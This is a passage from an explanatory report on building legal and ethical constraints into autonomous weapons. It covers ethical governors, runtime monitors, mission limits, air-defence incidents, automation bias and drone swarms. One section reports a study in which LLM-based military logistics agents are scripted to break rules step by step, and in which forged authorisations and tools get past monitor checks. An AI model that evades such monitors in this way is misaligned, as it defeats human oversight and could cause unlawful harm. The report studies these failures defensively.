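1. Turn sensor data, mission boundaries and outside intelligence into statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone".
2. Check that the identification of the target is certain enough for this mission.
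3. Test every active prohibition, and block the attack if it would breach even one.
4. Look for an active order that requires force in this situation. If there is none, hold fire and continue the mission.
5. Run the proportionality search, which can also block the attack.
6. Release the command to the weapon, or report the reason for blocking it to the planning software, which can look for another course of action.

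Leaving out proportionality, the logic is

$$\text{permitted} = \text{identified} \wedge \neg(F_1 \vee \dots \vee F_m) \wedge (O_1 \vee \dots \vee O_n)$$

where each $F$ is true if the attack would breach that prohibition, and each $O$ is true if that order requires force. With no orders loaded, the machine never fires. This is stricter than the law, which permits attacks on lawful targets but seldom requires them.

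New prohibitions can only reduce the number of permitted attacks, and new orders can only increase it. A single broad order, such as the prototype's "Enemy convoys must be engaged", may permit a great many. The default of holding fire therefore protects people only if commanders word their orders narrowly.

The team tested the governor on a simulated aircraft whose controller tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where the aircraft could attack. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack and reported which constraint applied. The other scenario was the earlier example of the convoy near a hospital. The attack breached no prohibition and the order about convoys applied, so the governor went on to the proportionality search and permitted a strike.

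The aircraft identified its targets correctly in both runs, and both went as designed, which shows that the logic works when its inputs are correct. But two staged scenes are too few to give an error rate. The team called accurate target discrimination a "major assumption" of the research and believed that it was "ultimately possible". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers weapons with built-in limits on offensive use, still describes turning constraints into signals that a machine can act on as the main unsolved difficulty.

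### Mission graphs with a branch for imminent breaches

The governor checks one attack at a time. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School and two companies have tried to build limits into the plan for a whole mission. Their paper, *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022), represents a mission as a graph of goals. Each goal has three exits: success, irrecoverable failure, and "constraint", which is for when the robot detects that continuing would breach an ethical limit.

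The constraint exit is separate because a robot that is about to breach a constraint often needs to respond differently from one that has failed. Suppose a robot boat's goal is to approach a suspicious vessel. If it succeeds, it moves on to identifying the vessel, and if its engine fails permanently, it asks to be recovered. If it detects people in the water, continuing might endanger them, so it stops and asks a commander what to do. A mission can also require the robot to consult a commander before any use of lethal force.

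Software can translate the graph into formal logic and check that:

- the robots can carry out every goal;
- no path through the mission breaches a constraint;
- at least one path might achieve the mission.

The last check is useful because a robot that never did anything would breach no constraint. A graph with ten goals has at most 30 exits, so a commander can also read all of it. Brutzman and colleagues prefer this approach to reinforcement learning, in which the reward for completing a mission might outweigh the reward for restraint.

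The proof covers the graph, but not the robot's perception. Brutzman and colleagues assume that the robot can recognise an imminent breach. If the robot boat doesn't detect the people in the water, it takes the success exit and runs them over, even though the proof is still valid. Another problem was that the logic language sometimes inferred that two separate things in the model were the same thing, and the team was exploring an alternative.

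### Legal tests on top of learned estimates

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) proposes a hybrid. A "cognitive" part, which may be learned, predicts and scores the results of each option. A "reasoning" part then applies written legal tests to those scores. The main variables are the expected military advantage ($MA$), the expected incidental harm to civilians ($IH$), and the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage ($p$).

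In the 2023 version by Zurek and colleagues, an option must pass five tests:

| Test | Condition |
|---|---|
| Choice of target | No other target offers a similar advantage with less harm |
| Proportionality | $IH/MA \le p$ |
| Minimising harm | No other option has a lower $IH/MA$ |
| Commander's goals | The option meets the minimum set for each goal |
| Treaties | The option uses no forbidden weapon or ammunition |

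Zurek and colleagues assume that a separate module has already removed unlawful targets, although they say that it would need sophisticated recognition. A commander could delegate only some of the tests, for example by judging proportionality personally and letting the machine minimise harm.

The ratio $p$ sets the same limit as the multiplier $k$ in the earlier example and equals $1/k$. If $k$ is 6, $p$ is about 0.17, so option A still fails with a ratio of 0.2 and option B still passes with about 0.06.

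Because the tests are in writing, their faults are easy to find, whereas similar faults in a trained network could go unnoticed for years. The test for minimising harm would choose an attack with an advantage of 100 and 10 casualties over one with an advantage of 10 and 2 casualties, because its ratio of casualties to advantage is lower. A lawyer could object that the duty is to reduce the harm itself. The proportionality formula printed in 2023 also appears to be the wrong way round, so that a larger military advantage makes an attack less likely to pass. The table uses the 2022 form.

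The learned part is harder to check. People would score many possible outcomes, and a model would learn to predict those scores, whatever opinions they reflected. Zurek and colleagues call this scoring the key difficulty. They note that every commander would prefer 5 civilian deaths to 10, but that it is less clear whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians in it. Their design may leave such judgments to the part that people can inspect least.

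### Enforcing rules while the machine runs

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) reports some measurements of how run-time enforcement performs for a robot that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and eat well. The robot has nine rules, each with a default and, in some cases, exceptions that begin with "unless". For example, if a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute, unless the patient has done too few repetitions. It then offers encouragement, unless the exercises have caused physical problems. In that case, it suspends the session and calls a nurse. The last exception that applies overrides the others.

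A default rule followed by exceptions suits the law on hospitals, but the order of the exceptions matters. A drafter could write "hold fire near a hospital, unless fighters are shooting from it, in which case an attack may be allowed, unless nobody has warned them, in which case hold fire". If fighters are shooting and nobody has warned them, the machine correctly holds fire. If the drafter swaps the two exceptions, the machine may attack without warning.

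The enforcement software chose the correct action in all 750 test cases. The researchers worked out the correct actions from the same rules and simulated the robot's perception. The tests therefore show that the software follows its rules, but not that a robot would notice a patient in pain. Enforcement added 76 milliseconds on average, during which a missile flying at 300 metres per second travels about 23 metres. The rule engine's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling a large rulebook would roughly quadruple it.

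A monitor also needs a memory, because a series of acceptable actions can add up to a violation. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) studies software agents that organise military evacuations and supplies, which do not control weapons. In one scenario, an agent requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and then changes the cargo list so that a note mentions ammunition. Each step is acceptable on its own, but an aircraft that then flew the route would be carrying ammunition across the front line under a medical emblem.

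Their monitor combines checks on location, on the order of events and on the content of text. It tries each action on a copy of its model of the world and lets the real action proceed only if the result passes. Without the monitor, all nine scripted attempts to cause a violation succeeded in each of two military settings. With all three checks, none succeeded, and the monitor refused no harmless sequence. Removing any one check let a substantial share of the attempts succeed. A weapon would need a similar memory of earlier events to keep track of cumulative harm.

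### What changes when a monitor can answer "unknown"

A monitor that can output only "allowed" or "forbidden" must choose one even when its sensors provide very little information. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines monitors with three possible outputs: "true" if the rule holds in every course of events that fits the observations, "false" if it holds in none, and "?" otherwise.

Suppose a drone proposes to attack an armoured vehicle, and a constraint forbids attacks when anyone else is within 50 metres. Smoke covers a third of that area, and the person detector has found nobody. A simple monitor checks only for detections and returns "allowed", treating a lack of evidence as evidence that nobody is there. A three-valued monitor returns "unknown" because the observations fit both an empty street and a street with someone behind the smoke. The drone then holds fire and circles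 to get a view from the other side.

Suppose a drone proposes 1,000 attacks, and a bystander is nearby in 100 of them. The view is clear in 700 cases and obscured in 300, with bystanders equally common in both. The detector finds 90% of bystanders in a clear view and 40% in an obscured one, and never raises a false alarm. If the view is obscured and the detector finds nobody, the three-valued monitor returns "unknown" and the drone looks again, which gives a clear view half the time. If the view is still obscured, the drone cancels the attack.

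| | "Allowed" unless the detector finds someone | "Unknown" when the view is obscured |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks carried out | 925 | 773 |
| Attacks with a bystander nearby | 25 | 8 |

In this example, answering "unknown" prevents 17 attacks near bystanders, but also 135 that would have endangered no bystanders. The benefit depends on what the machine does after answering "unknown". If it treated "unknown" as "allowed" when its battery ran low, many of the prevented attacks would happen after all.

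A second look is a form of active perception, in which a machine chooses its observations to resolve a doubt. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026) notes that poor observation tends to make safety margins too cautious, so better information can also permit attacks that a poorly informed monitor would block. But waiting doesn't always help. Bollig gives an example of a fault that always becomes detectable eventually, but with no limit on how long that takes, so a drone needs a deadline after which it returns home.

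Applied strictly, Bollig's definition would make a weapon unusable in most places, because observations can rarely rule out that someone is hiding in a ditch. Designers therefore need to allow for degrees of doubt. Kekatos and colleagues do this by classing a rule as satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The two "presumably" verdicts come from less reliable checks, such as searching text for suspicious words. When a rule is presumably violated, the monitor refuses the action under their cautious policy and refers it to an operator under the other. A drone without a radio link can only refuse. Both policies allow an action when the rule is presumably satisfied, which may be reasonable for cargo lists but seems too lenient for lethal force.

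### Whether moral evaluation is too hard to compute

Even with perfect information, a machine might not have time to work out the best action. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates the problem with a salad bar. Ingredients that taste good separately can taste terrible together, so finding the best salad may require considering every combination. With $n$ ingredients there are $2^n - 1$ possible salads, so 30 ingredients make 1,073,741,823. Considering them all at one per second would take about 34 years.

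Targets can combine in the same way, such as the transformers that supply a town's water plant. A planner therefore cannot score each target separately and add up the results. Choosing the best set from 30 such targets could mean comparing over a billion sets. A fast computer can manage that, but each additional target doubles the work. Stenseke finds that most of the moral problems in the analysis are intractable, meaning that the time to solve them grows too fast for any computer to handle large cases. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

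This conclusion matters less for a machine with few options. A drone that can attack, wait, look again or go home has four options to compare at any moment. But if it plans ten steps ahead, it has over a million possible sequences to compare, and about a trillion at twenty steps. A mission with few decisions is therefore easier to evaluate as well as to predict.

A decision with few options can still be hard to assess. Deciding whether to bomb a power station involves only two options, but a good answer may depend on hospitals, water pumps and repair crews. People wouldn't necessarily do better on an intractable problem, because they face the same combinations with less computing power. A runtime monitor only has to check whether a proposed action breaches a constraint, which is usually much quicker than finding the best action.

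### The checker inherits its sensors' errors

The most serious objection to all these designs is that a veto depends on the same uncertain perception as the system it checks. A written rule needs true-or-false facts, such as "a person is near the target", but a camera supplies pixels. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, point out that extracting such facts takes additional learned components, which are often brittle. A hybrid's written rules therefore depend on learned components. In the drone example, eight attacks near a bystander remained. The drone had a clear view before each one, but its detector missed the person. Allowing the answer "unknown" cannot prevent such errors, because the machine has no sign that anything is wrong.

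Kapoor and colleagues avoid some of these components by comparing the current image directly with reference images. In one example, a robot's gripper must not grasp an object, and the monitor raises an alarm when the image differs from reference pictures of an open gripper by more than 0.409. As the gripper closes over four frames, the difference rises from 0.327 to 0.427 and sets off the alarm. In tests, the method's results agreed well with what was actually happening, but its statistical guarantee holds only if new images resemble those used for calibration. Smoke, damage and deliberate deception make that hard to ensure in war.

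People can also supply false evidence. In one of Kekatos and colleagues' experiments, a forged authorisation satisfied a rule that should have stopped the agent. In another, three software tools bypassed one of the checks. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that a weapon's own operator might deceive it. For example, if a weapon may fire only in response to an attack, an operator who wants to strike first could feed it false signs of one.

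The best reply is that a veto can only remove attacks. If a checker misses a bystander and permits an attack, the same machine without a checker would have attacked anyway. The checker therefore makes each mission safer or leaves it unchanged, as long as commanders don't respond by sending the machine to more dangerous places. This condition is a weakness in the argument, because a commander who trusts the checker may well use the machine in a town instead of over open sea.

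Engineers can also give the checker different sensors. If two sensors each miss 10% of bystanders, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same bystander only 1% of the time. But if smoke blinds both sensors in 5% of cases, both will miss at least 5% of bystanders. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that controls robots, warns that a shared failure can disable both the check on an action and the fallback. It recommends testing safeguards together as well as separately.

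The reply is strongest for limits on area, time and the number of attacks. A checker can compare the machine's position with a boundary, read a clock and count attacks without determining whether a figure is a soldier. These measurements can fail too, for example when an enemy jams satellite navigation, but engineers can detect many such failures by comparing several instruments, and the machine can hold fire when the instruments disagree. The objection remains much more serious for constraints about surrender or bystanders, because they depend on recognising what the machine's sensors detect.

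## Limiting the mission and keeping people in the decision

Mission limits restrict the situations a robot can meet, so that fewer of its weaknesses matter even though its recognition is no better. For example, a drone that confuses tanks with combine harvesters endangers no farmers if it only flies over open desert.

Commanders have a strong legal reason to set such limits. Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, but the ICRC places the start at activation, because that is the last moment when a person can judge the attack. Each limit reduces the number of possible strikes that the commander has to vouch for.

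### What each limit does

An area limit reduces the number of objects the machine will come across. A time limit reduces how much can change after the commander last assessed the area. A limit on target type keeps the machine from attacking things whose status is hard to judge, and a limit on the number of attacks caps the damage if the other limits fail. The ICRC would also limit the situation, allowing these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A clock or a position sensor can't check that condition, so people have to establish and maintain it, for example with barriers.

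States have written limits like these into treaties before. In 1907 they agreed that drifting sea mines must become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions exempts some weapons that release fewer than ten small munitions, provided that each of these seeks a single target and can destroy and deactivate itself. But land mines show that states may later find such limits inadequate. In 1996 states tightened the rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines may stay active, and a year later most of them decided that this was not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them.

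### How the search area changes the risk

Suppose a drone searches for tanks in a district with 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and its classifier wrongly flags 1% of them. For a circular search area with radius $r$, the expected number of false targets is

$$0.5 \times 0.01 \times \pi r^2$$

With a radius of 1 km, this gives about 0.016, so roughly one mission in 64 would contain a false target. With the same classifier and a radius of 10 km, it gives about 1.6, so four missions in five would contain at least one.

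Time also matters because traffic moves. If a fifth of the vehicles are driving at 30 kilometres an hour in random directions, about six new ones will enter the small circle every hour, and about 60 will enter the large one.

| Search radius | Area | Civilian vehicles at launch | Expected false targets at launch | Expected false targets after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 3 km² | 1.6 | 0.016 | 0.08 |
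| 3 km | 28 km² | 14 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 10 km | 314 km² | 157 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

An hour in the air raises the figure by about 40% for the large circle but nearly quintuples it for the small one. A tight area limit is therefore much less useful without a tight time limit.

A cap on the number of attacks limits how many mistakes the drone can make but, unlike a smaller circle, does not make each attack more likely to be right. Suppose the area also contains five tanks, and the drone flags 90% of them. If it may attack only once and attacks the first vehicle it flags, it will hit a civilian vehicle about 26% of the time in the large circle and about 0.3% of the time in the small circle with the same five tanks.

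All these numbers depend on an estimate of traffic that somebody has to make before launch. If 60 cars carrying fleeing families drive into the small circle, the expected number of false targets rises by 0.6, despite the commander's careful choice of radius.

### When the radio link is lost

Jamming, hills and distance cut radio links, so the limits have to work without one. A machine can still check most of them by itself, but no one can tell it when they no longer fit the situation.

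| Limit | What the machine can still do without a link | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Compare its position with the boundary | Nobody can shrink the area when civilians enter it |
| Duration | Read its own clock | Nobody can end the mission early |
| Target type | Apply the same target profile | Nobody can report that a vehicle has changed its use |
| Number of attacks | Count its own attacks | It doesn't know what other weapons have already hit |

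The first row is weaker than it looks, because a jammer that cuts the radio may also block satellite navigation. Suppose a drone then has to estimate its position from its speed and heading, and after 30 km the estimate could be wrong by 600 metres. To be sure of staying inside a circle with a radius of 1 km, the drone must treat the outer 600 metres as forbidden, which leaves 16% of the area. If the designer ignores the error, the drone can use the whole circle but may attack things outside it.

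The Department of Defense directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its time and area limits to break off or get input from an operator. Without a communications link, it can only break off. But the directive does not require an autonomous weapon to stop solely because it loses the link. Until 2023, Pentagon policy also barred a drone built to attack only targets chosen by an operator from choosing its own when it lost contact. The current text has no such explicit ban, although a drone that began choosing its own targets would no longer fit the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

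Losing the link to the operator matters least when a person has already picked the target. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing an operator-selected target after the connection failed. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the targets on their screens, and the drones could correct their flight paths after losing the signal. In both cases, the machine finishes an attack that a person began, and the main remaining risk is that the situation changes in the last seconds.

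For weapons that nobody can supervise, the ICRC wants a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon, and a backup in case it fails. It also warns that this doesn't by itself meet the duty to take precautions. The choice of fallback also affects the enemy's behaviour. If jamming reliably sends a drone home, the enemy will jam it, and commanders will want a drone that continues its mission.

### The test near Bakhmut

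Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) recounts what Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker, told New Scientist in June 2026 about ten Ukrainian drones that attacked a field near Bakhmut. Operators switched the drones to an autonomous mode and sent them to the front with no connection and no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. People later flew ordinary drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

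The account rests on one developer in the drone industry. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. In August, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that, according to experts, there was still no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. The test probably took place, since Kokhanovskyy described it openly at an event hosted by Ukraine's embassy. The result is much less certain, because somebody inferred it from the air afterwards.

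If the description is accurate, the decision rule was very short:

$$\text{attack} = (\text{a person or vehicle is detected}) \wedge (\text{it is inside the area})$$

A rule like this does not cover whether the person is a soldier, what else the explosion might hit, or whether a second look is possible. The people who drew the boundary had to settle all of that beforehand, so drawing it was nearly the whole decision to kill. A reviewer would therefore learn more from the map than from the software.

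The reviewer would want to know how large the area was, when anyone had last watched it, and what reason there was to believe that no civilians or medics were inside. The published accounts don't answer these questions. The boundary may have protected civilians well if scouts had watched an open field for days and seen only soldiers, but very little if somebody drew it from an old map.

Even a carefully drawn boundary, though, can't exclude people wounded in the attack itself. The first drone to explode may leave soldiers too badly injured to defend themselves, and the law protects them from that moment. The other nine drones would still be searching the same area for people. The ICRC argues that if such weapons can't recognise surrender or injury, using them in swarms may breach the ban on fighting so that there are no survivors.

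It is also hard to investigate such an attack. Drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, according to Small Wars Journal. An onboard recorder doesn't help much if the drone blows itself up. The best record may be the one people make before launch, which would include the boundary, the evidence for it and the name of whoever approved it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a drone is jammed, only such earlier inputs remain relevant to liability, and fears that this could let operators escape blame. A compulsory written record would partly address this concern by showing what the operators knew and what they failed to check.

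According to Tom's Hardware, Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, but officials said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

### Approval, veto and limits set beforehand

People can take part in a decision to use force in several ways. An operator may have to approve each attack, which many writers call having a human "in the loop". An operator may supervise a machine that attacks by itself and be able to stop it ("on the loop"). Or people may set the limits before launch and take no further part. The UN expert group's phrase "human judgement and control" can cover all of these, depending on how readers interpret it.

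The same drone can often work with different degrees of human control. Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, though operators reportedly approve each attack. Official statements also blur the difference. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the Pentagon's directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive permits weapons that attack without an operator in the loop, though many need senior approval. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase American diplomats described in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting.

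Approval and veto differ most when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator faints, is busy or loses the link, a machine that needs approval holds fire, while one that attacks unless vetoed goes ahead. Operators also need different amounts of time to approve and to veto. The times below are rough guesses for an alert, trained operator.

| Form of control | What happens if nobody responds | Time needed at the moment of attack |
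|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack | No attack | About 20 seconds in a clear case, minutes if the operator has to consult someone |
| Supervising with a veto | The attack goes ahead | About 5 to 10 seconds to notice a mistake and stop the weapon |
| Limits set before launch | The attack goes ahead if it is within the limits | None, but perhaps hours of planning |

When a missile is two kilometres from a ship, the crew has seven seconds left, so approval is impossible and a veto is doubtful. If radar detects the same missile at 20 kilometres, the crew has 67 seconds, and either may be feasible. Better sensors can therefore give people time to decide. When the target is a parked truck, there is much more time, limited mainly by how long the drone can stay in the air.

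The directive defines a supervised weapon as one that an operator can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a weapon completes its attack in three seconds and its supervisor needs eight to notice an error, it doesn't meet that definition, even if it has a stop button.

The person needs enough time and must also use it well. In two well-documented air defence cases, people failed in almost opposite ways.

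### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, can fire automatically, but on that day the captain approved the launch.

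The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with the data Aegis recorded. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members had told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one had reported a code associated with F-14 fighters. That operator may have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport, because the equipment was set to listen at that distance and nobody had adjusted it as the airliner flew on.

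Fogarty found that the system had worked as designed, and attributed the misreadings largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had seen the same aircraft and judged that it wasn't a threat.

The displays made the mistake easier to make. The large screens showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude. During a gun battle, an operator had to read the altitude from a small panel of changing numbers and work out whether it was rising or falling. Investigators recommended showing altitude on the large screens.

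A simple constraint would probably have saved the airliner. Using the data that the crew misread, a program could have blocked firing at a climbing aircraft that was transmitting a civilian code, unless someone gave a separate order to override it. This is one of the better arguments for letting machines veto people's decisions as well as letting people veto machines. But the constraint would work only if the aircraft transmitted a correct code, and 15 years later the crew of another aircraft died partly because its code was missing.

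### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires at aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March, one hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a board of inquiry's findings on the loss of the Tornado. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, so it gave no friendly reply. The Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria for this class were very broad because engineers had based them on the many such missiles in service worldwide rather than on those Iraq might have. The battery also lacked some identification codes and good communications with its headquarters,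 which might have corrected the mistake.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The board found that they were fully trained, but that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. It also concluded that, if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A rule requiring a short delay could have prevented the shot, but would have put the battery in somewhat more danger if the missile had been real.

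In the F/A-18 case, a Patriot had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), officers ordered the launchers to be made ready in case they needed to fire. They did not realise that this order would in practice approve the attack, because a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire at once.

In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. Designers had expected heavy missile attacks, but Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Two fatal shootdowns in that many flights is a rate of about one in 20,000, which would look excellent in a laboratory. Because there were so few real targets, even this rate produced two wrongful attacks for every nine correct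 ones. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

The crew of the Vincennes misread correct information from their computer, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a computer that was wrong. People had the final say in both cases, so requiring a human decision would not have prevented the deaths. A clearer display and someone calm enough to read it might have helped on the Vincennes, and the Patriot crew might have done better with narrower criteria and practice in questioning them.

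### How readily people defer to a machine

Automation bias is one explanation for the Patriot cases. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for this bias in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants first identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Participants were given different descriptions of how well the analyst or system had performed in testing.

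People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-reliance, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A one-day training course could therefore move an operator from mild distrust to overconfidence. People also switched more readily when the task was hard and when they believed the adviser to be highly competent.

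Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, tested how people respond to random advice from a robot. Participants briefly saw images that marked people as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them from memory and decide whether to fire a simulated drone's missile. The robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed themselves, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

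In both experiments, people had committed to an answer before they received the machine's output. A common proposal for reducing automation bias is to have operators judge a target before they see the software's label. These results suggest that doing so won't be enough by itself.

The participants were students and members of the public with no military training, and no lives were at stake, so the results don't measure how often an air-defence crew would err. Trained crews could do better, although the Patriot crews were trained and their training taught them the wrong lesson. In a 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compared the US Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. They found that the two services had developed different habits of trust in broadly similar technology, which suggests that training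 and organisation can change how much people defer to it.

Suppose 5% of the attacks that a machine proposes are wrong, and an operator judging independently would catch 70% of those. If the operator always judged independently, 1.5% of all proposals would become wrongful attacks. If the operator deferred to the machine two-thirds of the time, about 3.8% would, so human approval would lose most of its benefit even though the procedure looked the same.

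Armed forces can measure how carefully operators check a robot's proposals. Airport security software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images to check whether screeners are paying attention. Trainers could do something similar in exercises by mixing deliberately wrong proposals in with the real ones and recording how many of the wrong ones each operator rejects. An operator who approves nearly all of them isn't providing much control, regardless of the role's official title. The test also needs correct proposals that look odd, because otherwise an operator could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

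### What tight limits cost

Military planners object that confining weapons to small areas and requiring human approval prevents some attacks that would have succeeded. A commander may also lose a ship while waiting for approval, in which case the delay has protected no one. The directive allows for part of this objection. It states that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets", and it exempts some supervised defences against sudden attacks on bases, ships and vehicles from the most senior review. The exemption covers only defences that target equipment, not people, and it suits the case where the objection is most convincing, defending a ship against missiles.

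As the objection says, tight search areas can also miss moving targets. If someone spotted a tank 20 minutes ago, and it can travel at 30 kilometres an hour, it may now be anywhere within 10 kilometres. To be confident of finding it, the drone would have to search the large circle, with its 1.6 expected false targets. The small circle works only if the sighting is less than two minutes old. Because the radius depends on the age of the information, commanders can keep a scout drone watching the tank until the armed one arrives, instead of enlarging the search area. This requires a second drone, which an enemy may shoot down.

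Jamming is the hardest part of the objection to answer, because a person can't approve a strike without some kind of link to the machine. But much of the gain from autonomy doesn't require machines to choose targets. Kateryna Bondar estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. In most such systems an operator still picks the target, and the drone flies only the last stretch on its own. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that jammers can't affect, though the cable limits their range. The military case for letting a machine choose is therefore strongest when a target appears after the link is lost, is beyond the reach of a cable, and couldn't have been selected earlier.

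The Bakhmut test offers little support for taking people out of the decision. Ten drones reportedly hit at most a few soldiers and a truck, and an academic quoted by New Scientist concluded that keeping people involved was militarily more effective. But one test with an unclear result can't settle the question, and newer software would probably do better.

The ICRC argues that an attacker who chooses a weapon too fast for anyone to stop can't then claim that stopping it wasn't feasible. If another weapon would have allowed a person to intervene and spare civilians, the legal duty to take precautions may require the attacker to use that weapon instead. This argument is stronger for a planned attack on a depot than for the defence of a ship under fire.

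No public data show how many attacks armed forces lose to approval delays or narrow boundaries. Armed forces could collect such data by recording each target that escaped while an operator was deciding, and checking afterwards what it was. Some would turn out to be military targets, such as tanks, and others would be civilian vehicles that the delay saved from attack. Until an armed force publishes such figures, a legislator has reason to accept the objection for missile defence at sea, but to ask for evidence before accepting it for a search among civilian traffic.

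## Weapons that act in groups and language models that help choose targets

Reviewers usually examine one weapon at a time, but armed forces often launch drones in groups. A decision rule that works well in one drone can fail when a hundred drones follow it at once, even if none of them malfunctions.

### How a sound rule fails in a group

Copies of the same classifier make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of 100 drones passes one bus a day, and that the classifier mistakes a bus for a troop carrier 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the group averages one mistake a day and makes ten or more on fewer than one day in ten million. But suppose the classifier always makes this mistake when frost covers the windows, which happens on one day in a hundred, and never makes it otherwise. The classifier is still 99% accurate and the group still averages one mistake a day, but all 100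 drones make the mistake on the same day. An armed force could make simultaneous mistakes less likely by loading different classifiers into different drones, but it would then have to test each classifier.

Drones can also attack the same target twice. If ten drones each choose one of ten tanks at random, they will attack only about 6.5 of the tanks on average, and three or four drones will attack a tank that another drone has already hit. This wastes drones, and it can be unlawful if the first explosion has left the crew unable to fight or if medics have reached the wreck. The second drone therefore has to check the scene again, even if its target was clearly lawful a minute earlier.

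Limits on the whole group can fail too. Suppose a commander allows ten attacks and the group has made nine. Three drones check the count in the same second, each finds that one attack is left, and all three attack. The group has made 12 attacks, although every drone followed the rule. Programmers can prevent this by making each drone reserve an attack before it fires, but that needs a working radio link. Without one, the commander can divide the allowance before launch and give each of ten drones one attack. The cap then holds whatever happens to the radio, but a drone that finds no target can't pass its attack to another. The same division works for civilian harm. If a commander accepts one expected civilian casualty from a mission with 100 drones, the limit for each drone is 0.01 expected casualties.

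The enemy's machines cause a different problem, because nobody can test against them properly. Suppose two armies patrol a ceasefire line with drones that may fire only when threatened, and both armies' rules treat a sharp turn towards the drone as a threat. A gust swings one drone towards the other, which turns sharply to keep it in view. Each turn counts as a threat under the other drone's rule, so both fire. Each rule is defensive and could pass its own army's review. A safer rule would let drones fire only in response to gunfire, but the army using it would lose some drones.

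### Why designers limit interactions

The number of pairs in a group of $n$ machines is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

This gives 45 pairs for 10 machines, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. At one minute per pair, testing the largest group would take 347 days of continuous work, and it would still miss faults that occur only when three machines interact. A group of 1,000 contains about 166 million combinations of three. If the drones are identical, one pair can represent many others that have similar positions, fuel and recent observations.

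Designers therefore try to prevent most interactions instead of testing them. They might split 1,000 drones into 100 groups of ten and give each group one square of a ten-by-ten grid. If drones respond only to others in their own square, 4,500 pairs remain, plus 180 borders between neighbouring squares, which together are less than 1% of the original number. But a truck can then escape by crossing a border. The groups can also still affect each other, because people who flee a strike in one square may run into the next.

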